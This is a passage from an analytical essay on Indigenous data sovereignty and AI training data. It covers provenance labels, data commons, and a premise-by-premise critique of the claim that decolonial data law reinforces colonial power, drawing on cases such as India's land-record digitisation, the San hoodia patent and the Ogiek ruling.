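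European law gives more help to copyright holders. They can reserve their rights against commercial data mining in a machine-readable form, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying such reservations. The community's label would probably not count as a reservation, because the university owns the rights. The university's most useful legal step would be to make the reservation on the community's behalf. The AI Act's requirement might still not apply to the company in the example, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model built only to transcribe speech as too narrow to be general-purpose. Research organisations can also mine material for scientific purposes despite a reservation.

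A login with terms of use would protect the recording better than any of this, because the company would have to accept a contract before downloading the file. But it would also make it harder for a Zapotec student in Los Angeles to hear the story, unless the archive and the community agreed on a simple way to let community members in.

### Who has adopted these tools

Archives and museums have done the most, and much of their work predates IEEE 2890. The National Museum of the American Indian in Washington has applied care notices to 50,000 belongings that it cannot yet return. Newfields, an art museum in Indianapolis, shows notices in its online catalogue beside the copyright status. DataCite, which issues permanent identifiers for research data, has had guidance on recording labels and notices since 2020.

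The University of Technology Sydney put a notice on a 2024 book about Indigenous research ethics, alongside a Creative Commons licence. Statisticians have been more cautious. The International Statistical Institute's *ISI Submission To OHCHR* (2025) describes a review of whether Indigenous data sovereignty had implications for the profession's code of ethics. The review took no position for or against Indigenous data sovereignty.

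The Australian Government published a framework for governing Indigenous data in May 2024. The GovLab, a research centre in New York, includes the framework in its *Selected Readings on Indigenous Data Governance* (2026), but also finds that legal recognition, capacity and standards are still developing in many places. No government appears to have written IEEE 2890 into law. Knowledge Ecology International (2026), a campaign group, drew the World Health Assembly's attention to it in May, but this publicity does not amount to adoption.

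There is little public evidence that large AI developers use the standard. Microsoft has worked on language models for Inuktitut and Māori, and quotes an executive who describes its partnerships with Indigenous communities as respectful and consensual. This is the company's own account, and a buyer or auditor would need to see the provenance records to check it.

Some communities have had to act after their data was taken. *IKTRACE* (2026) reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which covers a family of Indigenous languages in North America, forbids unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete material someone had improperly extracted. The project could make this demand because it had noticed the copying, but many communities will never find out that their data has been copied.

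### The proposal for data commons

On 22 September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab held a meeting in New York on Indigenous languages and AI. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that the proposal centred on data commons, shared arrangements in which communities set the conditions for access to their language and cultural data. For example, several Zapotec villages might pool recordings, appoint a committee to review requests to use them, and charge companies while letting local schools use them for free.

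A commons in this sense need not be open to everyone. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a fully open collection can violate a people's collective authority, and that a commons can legitimately restrict use to respect it. Pooling data should also give the villages more bargaining power, as it would for states that supply data.

The same three organisations had already launched an incubator for such projects in June. They invited Indigenous-led teams to apply for five or six places, with an international panel of Indigenous experts reviewing the applications. Successful teams get six months of workshops and mentoring. According to the GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, the incubator aims to help teams write proposals that funders will support, not to create the commons directly. Demand probably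 exceeds the available places, since a 2025 competition on data commons in general attracted more than 175 submissions.

The meeting created no binding rules. AIthropology Lab also points out that Microsoft helped convene the discussion in which communities were supposed to set their terms. Microsoft could bring money and engineers, but it also develops AI products that need language data. The community's committee should be able to refuse Microsoft as easily as anyone else, and it would be wise to keep the recordings on servers it can pay for without the company's help.

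### Who speaks for a people?

All of these tools need someone with the authority to grant or refuse permission. In the United States, 574 tribes have federal recognition and governments that an archive can contact. Peoples without recognition may have equally old claims but no office to contact. Three Zapotec villages might tell the same story and disagree about whether outsiders should hear it. Even where a government exists, a member who has moved to a city may not feel that it represents them.

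One reply is that museums and companies already deal with disputes over authority, such as heirs quarrelling over a painting, and do not conclude that they may use the work without asking. In its provenance record, an archive can name the village where the elder told the story, instead of just "the Zapotec", and note any disagreement. It could then keep the recording out of commercial datasets until the villages resolved the dispute. The company would lose the use of one recording, whereas releasing it would be hard to undo.

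### Open science

Many scientists think publicly funded data should be available to anyone, so others can check results and make new discoveries. If a community can withdraw health data, researchers may be unable to test published findings about that community. Restrictions on data could also make mainstream AI products work poorly in languages with few speakers.

Supporters of Indigenous control reply that careless reuse has also damaged science. Members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for diabetes research, and Arizona State University researchers used the samples in other studies, including ones on schizophrenia and ancient migration. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples. Akee expects people to be more willing to join research if they know protections will cover later uses of their data.

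Hospitals already restrict patients' records without abandoning research. An independent scientist could check a result inside a secure system that the community controls. A conflict remains when a community refuses all outside checks. Readers should then give the finding less weight, but the refusal does not entitle them to the data.

### Cost and backlog

The Passamaquoddy project took years and covered 31 cylinders. The Smithsonian's National Anthropological Archives alone has 11,400 sound recordings. The American Indian Records Repository, an underground federal store, holds more than 200,000 boxes and receives an average of 1,157 more a month. Each new box has about 2,500 sheets of paper, which adds nearly 2.9 million sheets a month. Environmental data is growing even faster. Dartmouth's *Recognizing Indigenous Rights in Environmental Data* (2025) puts worldwide collection at around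 274 terabytes a day, often from ecosystems that Indigenous peoples look after.

Institutions can't consult a community about every sheet, but they can apply one notice to a whole collection and leave the detailed work until later. Once someone has written a provenance record, software can copy it automatically. But elders still have to listen to recordings, and a small community may receive requests from dozens of museums at once. The institutions that collected the material have had the use of it for decades, so they should pay for that time.

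### Data already taken

A provenance rule adopted now does not retrieve copies that developers have already made. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, is working on this problem at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place in New Zealand's Wairarapa region. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that people there are considering how to bring back data about their land and water and host it on their own land. Getting a copy would help them use the data but would not make the previous holders delete theirs.

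Regulators can, in principle, order a company to delete a model trained on misused data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company that had misled its users, to delete facial recognition models it had built with their pictures. That order was based on deception of consumers, so a Zapotec elder whose voice was used to train a model, but who had never used the company's product, would have a much harder case. A regulator would also have to find the elder's voice among thousands of recordings in the training set, and without a provenance record it might have only an untitled 30-second segment of speech to identify it by.

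## Can efforts to decolonise data law strengthen the powers they oppose?

A rule meant to protect a people's data can strengthen someone else's control over it. For example, a government might take control of the data from a foreign company and then keep it. Roberts and Montoya claim more broadly that attempts at decolonisation will only strengthen colonialism unless Indigenous and marginalised peoples are at the centre. If they are right, a well-meant data law written without those peoples would be worse than no law.

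### The argument, premise by premise

Roberts and Montoya spread the argument over several sections of *Decolonisation, Global Data Law, and Indigenous Data Sovereignty*. It seems to have five premises:

1. Colonial domination outlasts independence. They cite Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, who in 1965 described states that look sovereign from outside while foreign capital controls them.
2. Companies that collect data for profit continue this domination, because they take value from people's lives much as colonisers took it from land.
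3. Colonialism paved the way for capitalism, so nobody can end one without overhauling the other.
4. Outsiders with good intentions cause harm when they decide for others. Besides the water project in Burundi, they mention American government bodies that released tribes' COVID-19 data without permission.
5. Decolonisation should start from the rights of the people colonialism harmed most, and the methods will become clearer from there.

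Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. If data collection and capitalism continue colonial domination, a law that leaves both alone will fail to end it, but that failure does not necessarily give anyone more power. The charity in Burundi put people at risk without gaining any obvious control over them. Starting from the rights of those most harmed is a good way to work out what the harm is, but it is less clear that it helps anyone work out how to break up a cloud computing monopoly.

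The claim is only that these peoples' central role is necessary, which leaves open whether it is enough. If a project they led still failed, that would not count against the claim.

### How much of this Couldry and Mejias hold

The sentence about reinforcing colonialism comes from Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*. They write that struggles against data extraction must include, and be defined by, the widest possible range of peoples, or "the practice of struggle" will reinforce the colonialism it claims to challenge. Roberts and Montoya reasonably applied this to debates on global legal standards, since Couldry and Mejias also say that people usually excluded from debates on legal policy and computing standards should lead those debates. But Couldry and Mejias give no example of a struggle that had this effect.

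The blog version by Accel AI credits the right article, but the later paper credits one from 2019. This looks like a slip, because the paper also credits the 2019 article for a sentence about physical violence that appears word for word in the 2021 article.

*Making data colonialism liveable* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019) offers a possible mechanism, borrowed from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who defended colonial conquest. In Schmitt's account, European powers seized land overseas without any conventional legal right to it, and international law then turned "effective occupation" into ownership. Europeans justified this by their supposedly superior knowledge, and treated a scientific map of a territory as a kind of title to it. Couldry and Mejias see a parallel in companies that collect data first and justify it by the knowledge that Big Data will bring. Lawmakers then debate the consequences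 of the collection without challenging the collection itself. For instance, a statute that limits how long a company may keep recordings of people still allows the company to make them.

Couldry and Mejias write that "legal reform must play some part", though they have little interest in partial fixes, such as rules for the algorithms that arrange news feeds. They credit the GDPR with an important symbolic challenge to the idea that processing personal data is a normal part of business. But they object that it relies on consent, which means little when a company can infer things about one person from data about thousands of others. Their programme for a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement includes taxes and sanctions on large technology companies, which legislatures would have to enact.

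### The tension over existing law

Roberts and Montoya go further than the people they cite in stating that amending data laws reproduces colonialism. This is hard to square with their call for Indigenous data sovereignty to guide a global data law. They want the CARE principles to be more than principles, presumably enforceable rules. They also support efforts that work through existing law. They welcome Mexico's heritage law and a 2019 Colombian court ruling that recognised nature as a victim of the country's armed conflict, and they describe the Native American Rights Fund, which brings cases in American courts, as well placed to defend Indigenous data.

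If the statement about amending laws is meant literally, a global data law has to wait until capitalism is gone, and most of their practical suggestions are pointless. They might instead mean that legal change helps for a while but is not enough. Their conclusion opens with a quotation that allows for this, in which the American writer Audre Lorde writes that the master's tools may let people "temporarily beat him at his own game".

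The problem may instead be who makes the amendments. Lorde was speaking in 1979 at a feminist conference that had invited hardly any Black women to its panels, so her complaint was partly about who took part. On this reading, an amendment reproduces colonialism when the peoples concerned do not lead the work. This reading fits the rest of the paper best and is the only one that anyone could test soon.

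### Four ways an effort could backfire

An effort to decolonise data law reinforces domination if the stronger party ends up with more control, or a better legal claim, than it would have had without it. An effort that simply leaves control where it was has failed, but it has not reinforced domination.

| How it could backfire | Case | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| A state claims the data and overrides peoples within it | Land records in India | Some families' hold on their land became weaker, but the programme was not an attempt at decolonisation |
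| Better-placed people take over the cause | An Indian telecoms company | An elite used the language, with no proof that this increased its power |
| Institutions adopt the words and transfer nothing | Canada on Indigenous data sovereignty | Little change so far, and some money |
| Payment turns shared knowledge into a commodity | The San and a patented plant | A patent holder kept its rights, and the San gained a share |

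### When a state takes control

Couldry and Mejias warn that technological sovereignty can be as threatening as data colonialism when practised as nationalism. They give Russia and Iran as examples. Russia has since promoted its own UN resolution on AI as a way to escape the dictates of a few states and corporations. India's digitisation of land records shows in more detail what state control of data can do to a people with little say in it.

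The programme has a reasonable aim, because clear records should reduce disputes over land and property. These disputes make up about two-thirds of civil cases in Indian courts, according to research by the legal group Daksh that Dawn reported. But in Jharkhand, an eastern state where Adivasis are nearly a third of the population, officials put the records online without telling villagers or getting their consent, as the Pulitzer Center's *In the Land of Birsa Munda's Rebellion, a New Dispossession* (2026) reports.

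In 2023, Basingh Munda, a farmer in the village of Daragama, found that an online tax receipt listed his family's land as 52 acres and 5 dismil. The family's older record showed 52 acres and 52 dismil (a dismil is a hundredth of an acre). Someone may have dropped a digit, but the family lost nearly half an acre on paper. Munda asked for a correction in 2023 and 2024, and the record was still wrong in January 2025.

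Others lost much more. OpenGlobalRights' *Digital agriculture* reports that in the village of Naya Toli, the new registry assigned 108 acres in 2019 to a previous owner who had sold the land to 19 families in 1973. In the central state of Madhya Pradesh, Virsing Gond said the digital records listed 40 acres of his land under other people's names, although he had held it for 60 years. Down To Earth's *Dalits and Adivasis in Madhya Pradesh allege digital land records fudged* adds that in many such cases the new "owners" have taken possession.

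The transfer to a database also left out information that villagers could have supplied. Jharkhand's older records included village notes on matters such as irrigation, social organisation and pending disputes. Save the Khatiyan, a group of activists, lawyers and researchers, found that most of the online processes had skipped these notes, and that some entries had the wrong name or a plot number of zero. A local activist said that officials had previously visited villages from time to time, discussed competing claims and then updated the records.

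Sukesh Ranjan, a local land official, defended the change by comparing it to online banking. He acknowledged that records were missing and that corrections were still under way after eight years, but could not say when they would end. The state had admitted errors in a 2020 circular and gone back to collecting land tax by hand in some areas. Villagers bear the cost of officials' mistakes, and one activist told Pulitzer Center that people sometimes spend 60,000 to 70,000 rupees to correct a record.

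This is good evidence that digitisation weakened some Adivasi families' hold on their land and, where a new owner moved in, helped to dispossess them. But journalists look for cases that went wrong, and nobody has compared the share of faulty entries in the digital records with the share in the paper ones, which also contained mistakes and forgeries. The errors are as consistent with carelessness as with a deliberate attempt by the government to take the land, which some villagers suspect.

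Digital mapping can also help forest peoples claim customary rights when they help to make the maps. *Digital mapping for inclusive rights on forest land and resources* is about work by Pradan, a development organisation, in the state of Odisha, where a 2006 law lets forest dwellers make such claims.

The main weakness of the land-record case is that India's government was modernising its administration and did not present this as decolonisation. Oil is a closer precedent. After independence, many governments claimed permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the principle in 1962. Nigeria's 1969 petroleum law gave all oil to the state. Oil production polluted the land of the Ogoni people in the Niger Delta, who received little of the revenue. In 2001 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Nigeria had violated their right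 to dispose freely of their wealth. The anti-colonial principle had strengthened the government's claim against a people inside its borders, but it did not create that claim, because British colonial law had already given Nigeria's minerals to the Crown.

Mudeyi and Effoduh compare data sovereignty to this earlier struggle over resources and offer India's national AI strategy as a possible model for the Global South. They recognise that AI surveillance can serve domestic elites as well as foreign powers. But unless it also gave peoples rights against their own state, a treaty that made data a national resource could leave Adivasis without control over their data, as the oil laws left the Ogoni without control over the oil on their land.

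Keeping data in the country may not even shift much power to the state. *Decolonial Data Law and Governance* (de Souza, Mukiri Smith and Taylor, 2024) describes large technology companies building data centres in poorer countries for the cheaper water and electricity.

### When better-placed people take over

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, of Georgetown University, gives the fullest account of this danger in *Elite Capture* (2022). Elite capture happens when the better-off members of a group, or institutions outside it, steer a shared project towards their own interests. Táíwò thinks this can happen without a conspiracy, because people with money, education and contacts are more likely to be in the room when decisions are made.

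A committee that follows the advice to put marginalised peoples at the centre will usually listen to whoever has managed to attend, perhaps a professor with a visa and good English. Táíwò calls handing authority to such a person "deference politics". It can change nothing for the committee or for the people outside it. He prefers "constructive politics", which means building institutions that those people can use and control.

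In January 2019 Mukesh Ambani, India's richest man, called for a movement against "data colonisation" and compared it with Gandhi's struggle against British rule. He said that Indians, not global corporations, should own and control Indian data. His company, Reliance, owned Jio, a mobile network with hundreds of millions of customers, and would have gained from limits on its foreign rivals. In 2020 Facebook and Google together invested about $10 billion in Jio's parent company.

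The Reliance case shows that a billionaire can use the language of data colonialism as easily as a farmer can, and reach a larger audience. The evidence does not establish that Reliance used this language to strengthen its own position and then shared the gains with the companies it had criticised. Jio had grown through cheap data plans before the speech, and India's 2023 privacy law still allows most data transfers abroad.

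Sponsors can also take over a project, as in the paradox of participation that Png describes. So far the evidence mostly shows that this limits participants' influence, and rarely that it leaves the sponsor stronger than it would have been without their participation.

### When institutions take only the words

In *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012), Eve Tuck, an Unangax̂ scholar from Alaska, and K. Wayne Yang argue that decolonisation means returning Indigenous land and life, and is not a general word for making schools or societies fairer. They describe several "settler moves to innocence", ways for settlers to relieve their guilt without giving up land, power or privilege. One is to treat changing people's minds as the same as changing who owns the land.

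Tuck and Yang also object to calling every form of oppression colonisation. They write that "we are all colonized" may be true but implies that nobody is a settler. Roberts and Montoya say in their conclusion that "we are all colonised" and that this connects people, so by Tuck and Yang's standard they make the mistake they warn against. Mejias (2019), in *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, is more careful, saying only that privileged people can learn from those who have resisted colonialism for centuries, and should build solidarity with them.

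Applying Tuck and Yang's test to data would mean checking who holds the files and can refuse a request for them after the announcement. Canada says that Indigenous data sovereignty must extend to algorithms, but has no central legal framework for it. It has transferred some control by paying for surveys that First Nations run themselves, but it has given up much less legal power than its statements call for.

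This is a failure to change, at least so far. Showing that the statement reinforced existing powers would require evidence that it had weakened the pressure for a law, for instance by satisfying campaigners enough that they stopped. A statement can also have the opposite effect. Canada's qualified endorsement of UNDRIP in 2010 seemed to have little substance, but the act of 2021 followed. Tuck and Yang explain well why institutions find the words attractive, but they do not measure the effects of using them.

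Researchers also use decolonial language. *Decolonial AI*, a 2020 article by Marie-Therese Png and Google DeepMind's Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac, proposed using decolonial theory to make AI more ethical. Couldry and Mejias note that it aimed to reform AI's fairness, accountability and transparency, and did not challenge the wider taking of data. Three researchers cannot give away a company's data, so their article is weak evidence of Google's intentions. Within the field, *Against decolonial reductionism* warns about how scholars invoke decolonial ideas, and recalls the Argentine theorist Walter Mignolo's invitation to treat decoloniality as a practice.

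Environmental language can work in a similar way. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Disruptive Technologies*, agribusiness companies ran big-data trials on Adivasi territory in Andhra Pradesh to meet their own "sustainability goals", without the residents' knowledge.

### When payment turns knowledge into a commodity

Some reformers want people to own their data and charge companies for it. Couldry and Mejias oppose this because it could legitimise data collection without questioning its purpose. A person who sells a day's location records for a few cents has accepted that daily life can be recorded and sold. Poorer people would also find the offer harder to refuse.

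Their argument concerns individuals, but a people faces a similar problem when it sells knowledge it shares with others. The San of southern Africa have long chewed hoodia, a succulent plant, to hold off hunger and thirst. In the 1990s the CSIR, South Africa's state research council, patented the plant's appetite-suppressing compounds without consulting the San. After publicity and negotiations, the two sides signed an agreement in 2003 under which the CSIR kept the patents and the San would get 6 per cent of its royalties and 8 per cent of the payments it received when development reached certain stages.

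Pfizer gave up on the plant that year and Unilever in 2008, so the San never received the large royalties people had expected. The CSIR still benefited from the agreement, because people who could have kept contesting its patents had accepted them. That is close to the danger Couldry and Mejias describe. But without an agreement, the CSIR would probably have kept the patents anyway and paid the San nothing. The San also became more experienced negotiators. In 2017 they published their own code of ethics for researchers, and in 2019 they and the Khoi signed an agreement with South Africa's rooibos tea industry.

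A benefit-sharing rule for AI could lead to the same mixture of gain and loss. If three Zapotec villages shared a story and one licensed it to a company, that village might get a clinic tool it wanted, but the other two could no longer keep the story from the company. Requiring every village with a claim to agree would protect those that refuse, but it would also let one village stop the others from using their own heritage as they liked.

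### Is the colonial framing right?

Another philosopher, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò of Cornell University (not the theorist of elite capture, who has almost the same name), rejects much of the decolonial project. In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), Táíwò accepts decolonisation as the end of foreign rule but opposes the demand that former colonies also give up any idea or institution with a trace of the colonial past. Táíwò argues that this demand confuses modernity with Europe and treats Africans as if they could not choose ideas such as individual rights and make them their own.

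For Táíwò, resembling the GDPR does not necessarily make a Kenyan privacy statute suspect. When Kenyan organisations used the statute against Worldcoin, they were arguably using their own law. The sociologist Antonio Casilli had raised a related worry about digital work in 2017. As Couldry and Mejias summarise it, people who talk carelessly about colonialism treat every unequal relationship between countries as neocolonial and present former colonies as mere victims.

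A supporter of decolonisation could reply that choices made under pressure are only partly free. Kenya had its own reasons to protect privacy, but it also knew that data from Europe flows more easily to countries with European-style laws. Táíwò's argument is strongest against those who reject an idea because of its origin, and much weaker against a people who want their land records corrected or their recordings returned.

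Other critics accept that companies exploit people's data but think the comparison with colonialism is loose. María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord object that data collection lacks the brutal violence of historical colonialism, so "data extractivism" would be a better name. Monika Halkort's *On the Coloniality of Data Relations* argues for studying data colonialism in its historical setting and examines a case from historical Palestine.

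Couldry and Mejias reply that colonisers' methods always varied, and that law and scientific classification often replaced physical force, but the belief that a few people were entitled to the world's resources stayed the same. They add that a general theory can oppose a worldwide practice without assuming it works the same way everywhere. This is a fair defence of using the comparison to study how companies justify themselves, but it is less helpful for comparing harms. A Londoner whose shopping habits end up in a database has not lost what Virsing Gond lost. Couldry and Mejias accept that the consequences are worse where data extraction overlaps with the legacy of historical colonialism. The backfire claim is also clearest there, because one can see who gains the land.

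A separate objection is that the category of Indigenous knowledge is romantic. The anthropologist Adam Kuper argued in *The Return of the Native* (2003) that many claims made for Indigenous peoples depend on outdated ideas about unchanging cultures. In 1995 the political scientist Arun Agrawal questioned whether a clear line separates Indigenous from scientific knowledge. He also warned that storing such knowledge in central archives would mainly benefit people with the means to use them, a concern that now seems to apply to AI training.

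Roberts and Montoya invite Kuper's criticism when they say that Indigenous communities share an "inherent connection to the natural world". The Woodland Cree First Nation, which plans to build a data centre, does not fit that description very well. But a people's claim to its data need not depend on special wisdom or an unchanged way of life. The Passamaquoddy can object to the commercial use of songs because their ancestors made them. The heirs of a French composer likewise do not have to prove that they live in harmony with nature to claim rights in the composer's music.

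### International lawyers and the choice between reform and rejection

The same dispute over existing law divides a school of lawyers known as Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL). They broadly agree that European powers shaped international law to justify conquest and that it still favours rich states, but they disagree about what to do with it.

In 2000, Makau Mutua, a Kenyan-American law professor, called the international legal system illegitimate and "predatory", and wanted an alternative. B. S. Chimni, an Indian scholar, warned in a 2006 manifesto against giving up on law altogether, because he thought international law also gives weak states some protection, however fragile. For example, the rule against invading a neighbour matters most to countries that could not win a war.

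Mudeyi and Effoduh criticise international law but also want to use it. They write that law is never neutral, and that bilateral investment treaties and WTO rules on intellectual property limit what African governments can do about foreign companies. They also want international law to recognise data sovereignty as a fundamental principle, and they see a UN treaty on AI as a chance to redistribute authority. These positions are compatible, just as a trade union can think employment law favours employers and still campaign for a higher minimum wage.

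But their proposals are mostly for states. They would guarantee the Global South a place in the bodies that set AI standards, which would help a Kenyan ministry more directly than it would help the Ogiek. To answer Roberts and Montoya, a reformed treaty would also need to specify what peoples within those states could demand.

### Refusal, reform from inside and parallel institutions

Peoples who distrust the existing rules can refuse to take part, try to change the rules from inside, or build institutions of their own.

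The best-known refusal concerns land. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the United States had taken in 1877. The tribes have never accepted the money, which has grown with interest to more than $1 billion, because they want the land and fear that payment would end their claim to it. In *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014), the Dene political scientist Glen Coulthard gives a broader reason for refusal. A people that accepts recognition on a state's terms may strengthen the state's authority to decide. But refusal has left the Sioux with neither the money nor the Black Hills, and some of their communities are among the poorest in the United States. Similarly, a people that refuses every AI developer may keep its recordings safe but find that no medical interpreting tool works in its language. Refusal also has no effect on data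 that companies already hold.

Working within the system can change binding rules, as Māori claimants found with New Zealand's trade agreement with the EU. But the ministry they worked through can now cite their involvement when it defends the agreement. The claimants limited this risk by continuing to criticise the agreement, which would be harder for an adviser who has to keep negotiations confidential.

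A people that builds its own institution can follow its own rules from the start, as Te Hiku Media did with its platform and licence. But the institution needs money every year, and a funder may withdraw. If someone breaks the licence, the institution also depends on courts it does not control.

These strategies work better together. Te Hiku could refuse the large platforms because it had somewhere else to put its archive. Māori negotiators have more influence when they can say that their people will withhold data if the talks fail. A community that has already lost control of its recordings has less to withhold, so it may have to rely mainly on reform, even though it has the best reasons to distrust reform.

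### What would refute the backfire claim

The claim that anti-colonial reforms always reinforce the powers they oppose when they exclude Indigenous and marginalised peoples needs clearer terms before anyone can test it. Putting these peoples at the centre could mean that they choose their own representatives, who can propose text and block a decision. Reinforcing the powers a reform opposes could mean that a state or company ends up with more control than it would have had without the reform. One clear case of an anti-colonial reform that excluded these peoples and still gave them more power would then refute the claim.

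The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights may be such a case. African governments adopted it in 1981 and committed themselves in its preamble to eliminating colonialism and neo-colonialism. Indigenous peoples had no central part in writing it. The Ogiek later used it to challenge Kenya for evicting them from the Mau Forest, and in 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled in their favour. In 2022 the court ordered Kenya to pay them about 158 million shillings in compensation and give them title to their ancestral land. Kenya evicted Ogiek families again in late 2023, so the charter has strengthened their legal claim much more than their hold on the forest, but they would probably not have been better off without it.

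Indigenous organisations also had little part in writing ILO Convention 169, yet it has helped an Indigenous people in court. In 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights drew on the convention when it ruled against Ecuador for letting an oil company explore the Sarayaku people's land without consulting them.

Supporters of the claim could answer that the Ogiek put themselves at the centre later, when they went to court. That is sensible, but it changes the claim, because exclusion from the drafting would no longer be enough to make a reform backfire. If supporters also counted every success as proof that the right people had been at the centre, no finding could refute the claim.

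A more modest claim is that leaving people out makes backfiring more likely. Jharkhand could test this fairly cheaply. Officials could have village councils check each land record before it goes online in some randomly chosen villages, and keep the current procedure in the rest. After two years, researchers could compare how much land families had lost in the records, how many had won it back and what that had cost them. If losses were the same in both groups, the checks would have made no difference to this harm, and supporters of the modest claim would need better evidence from elsewhere.
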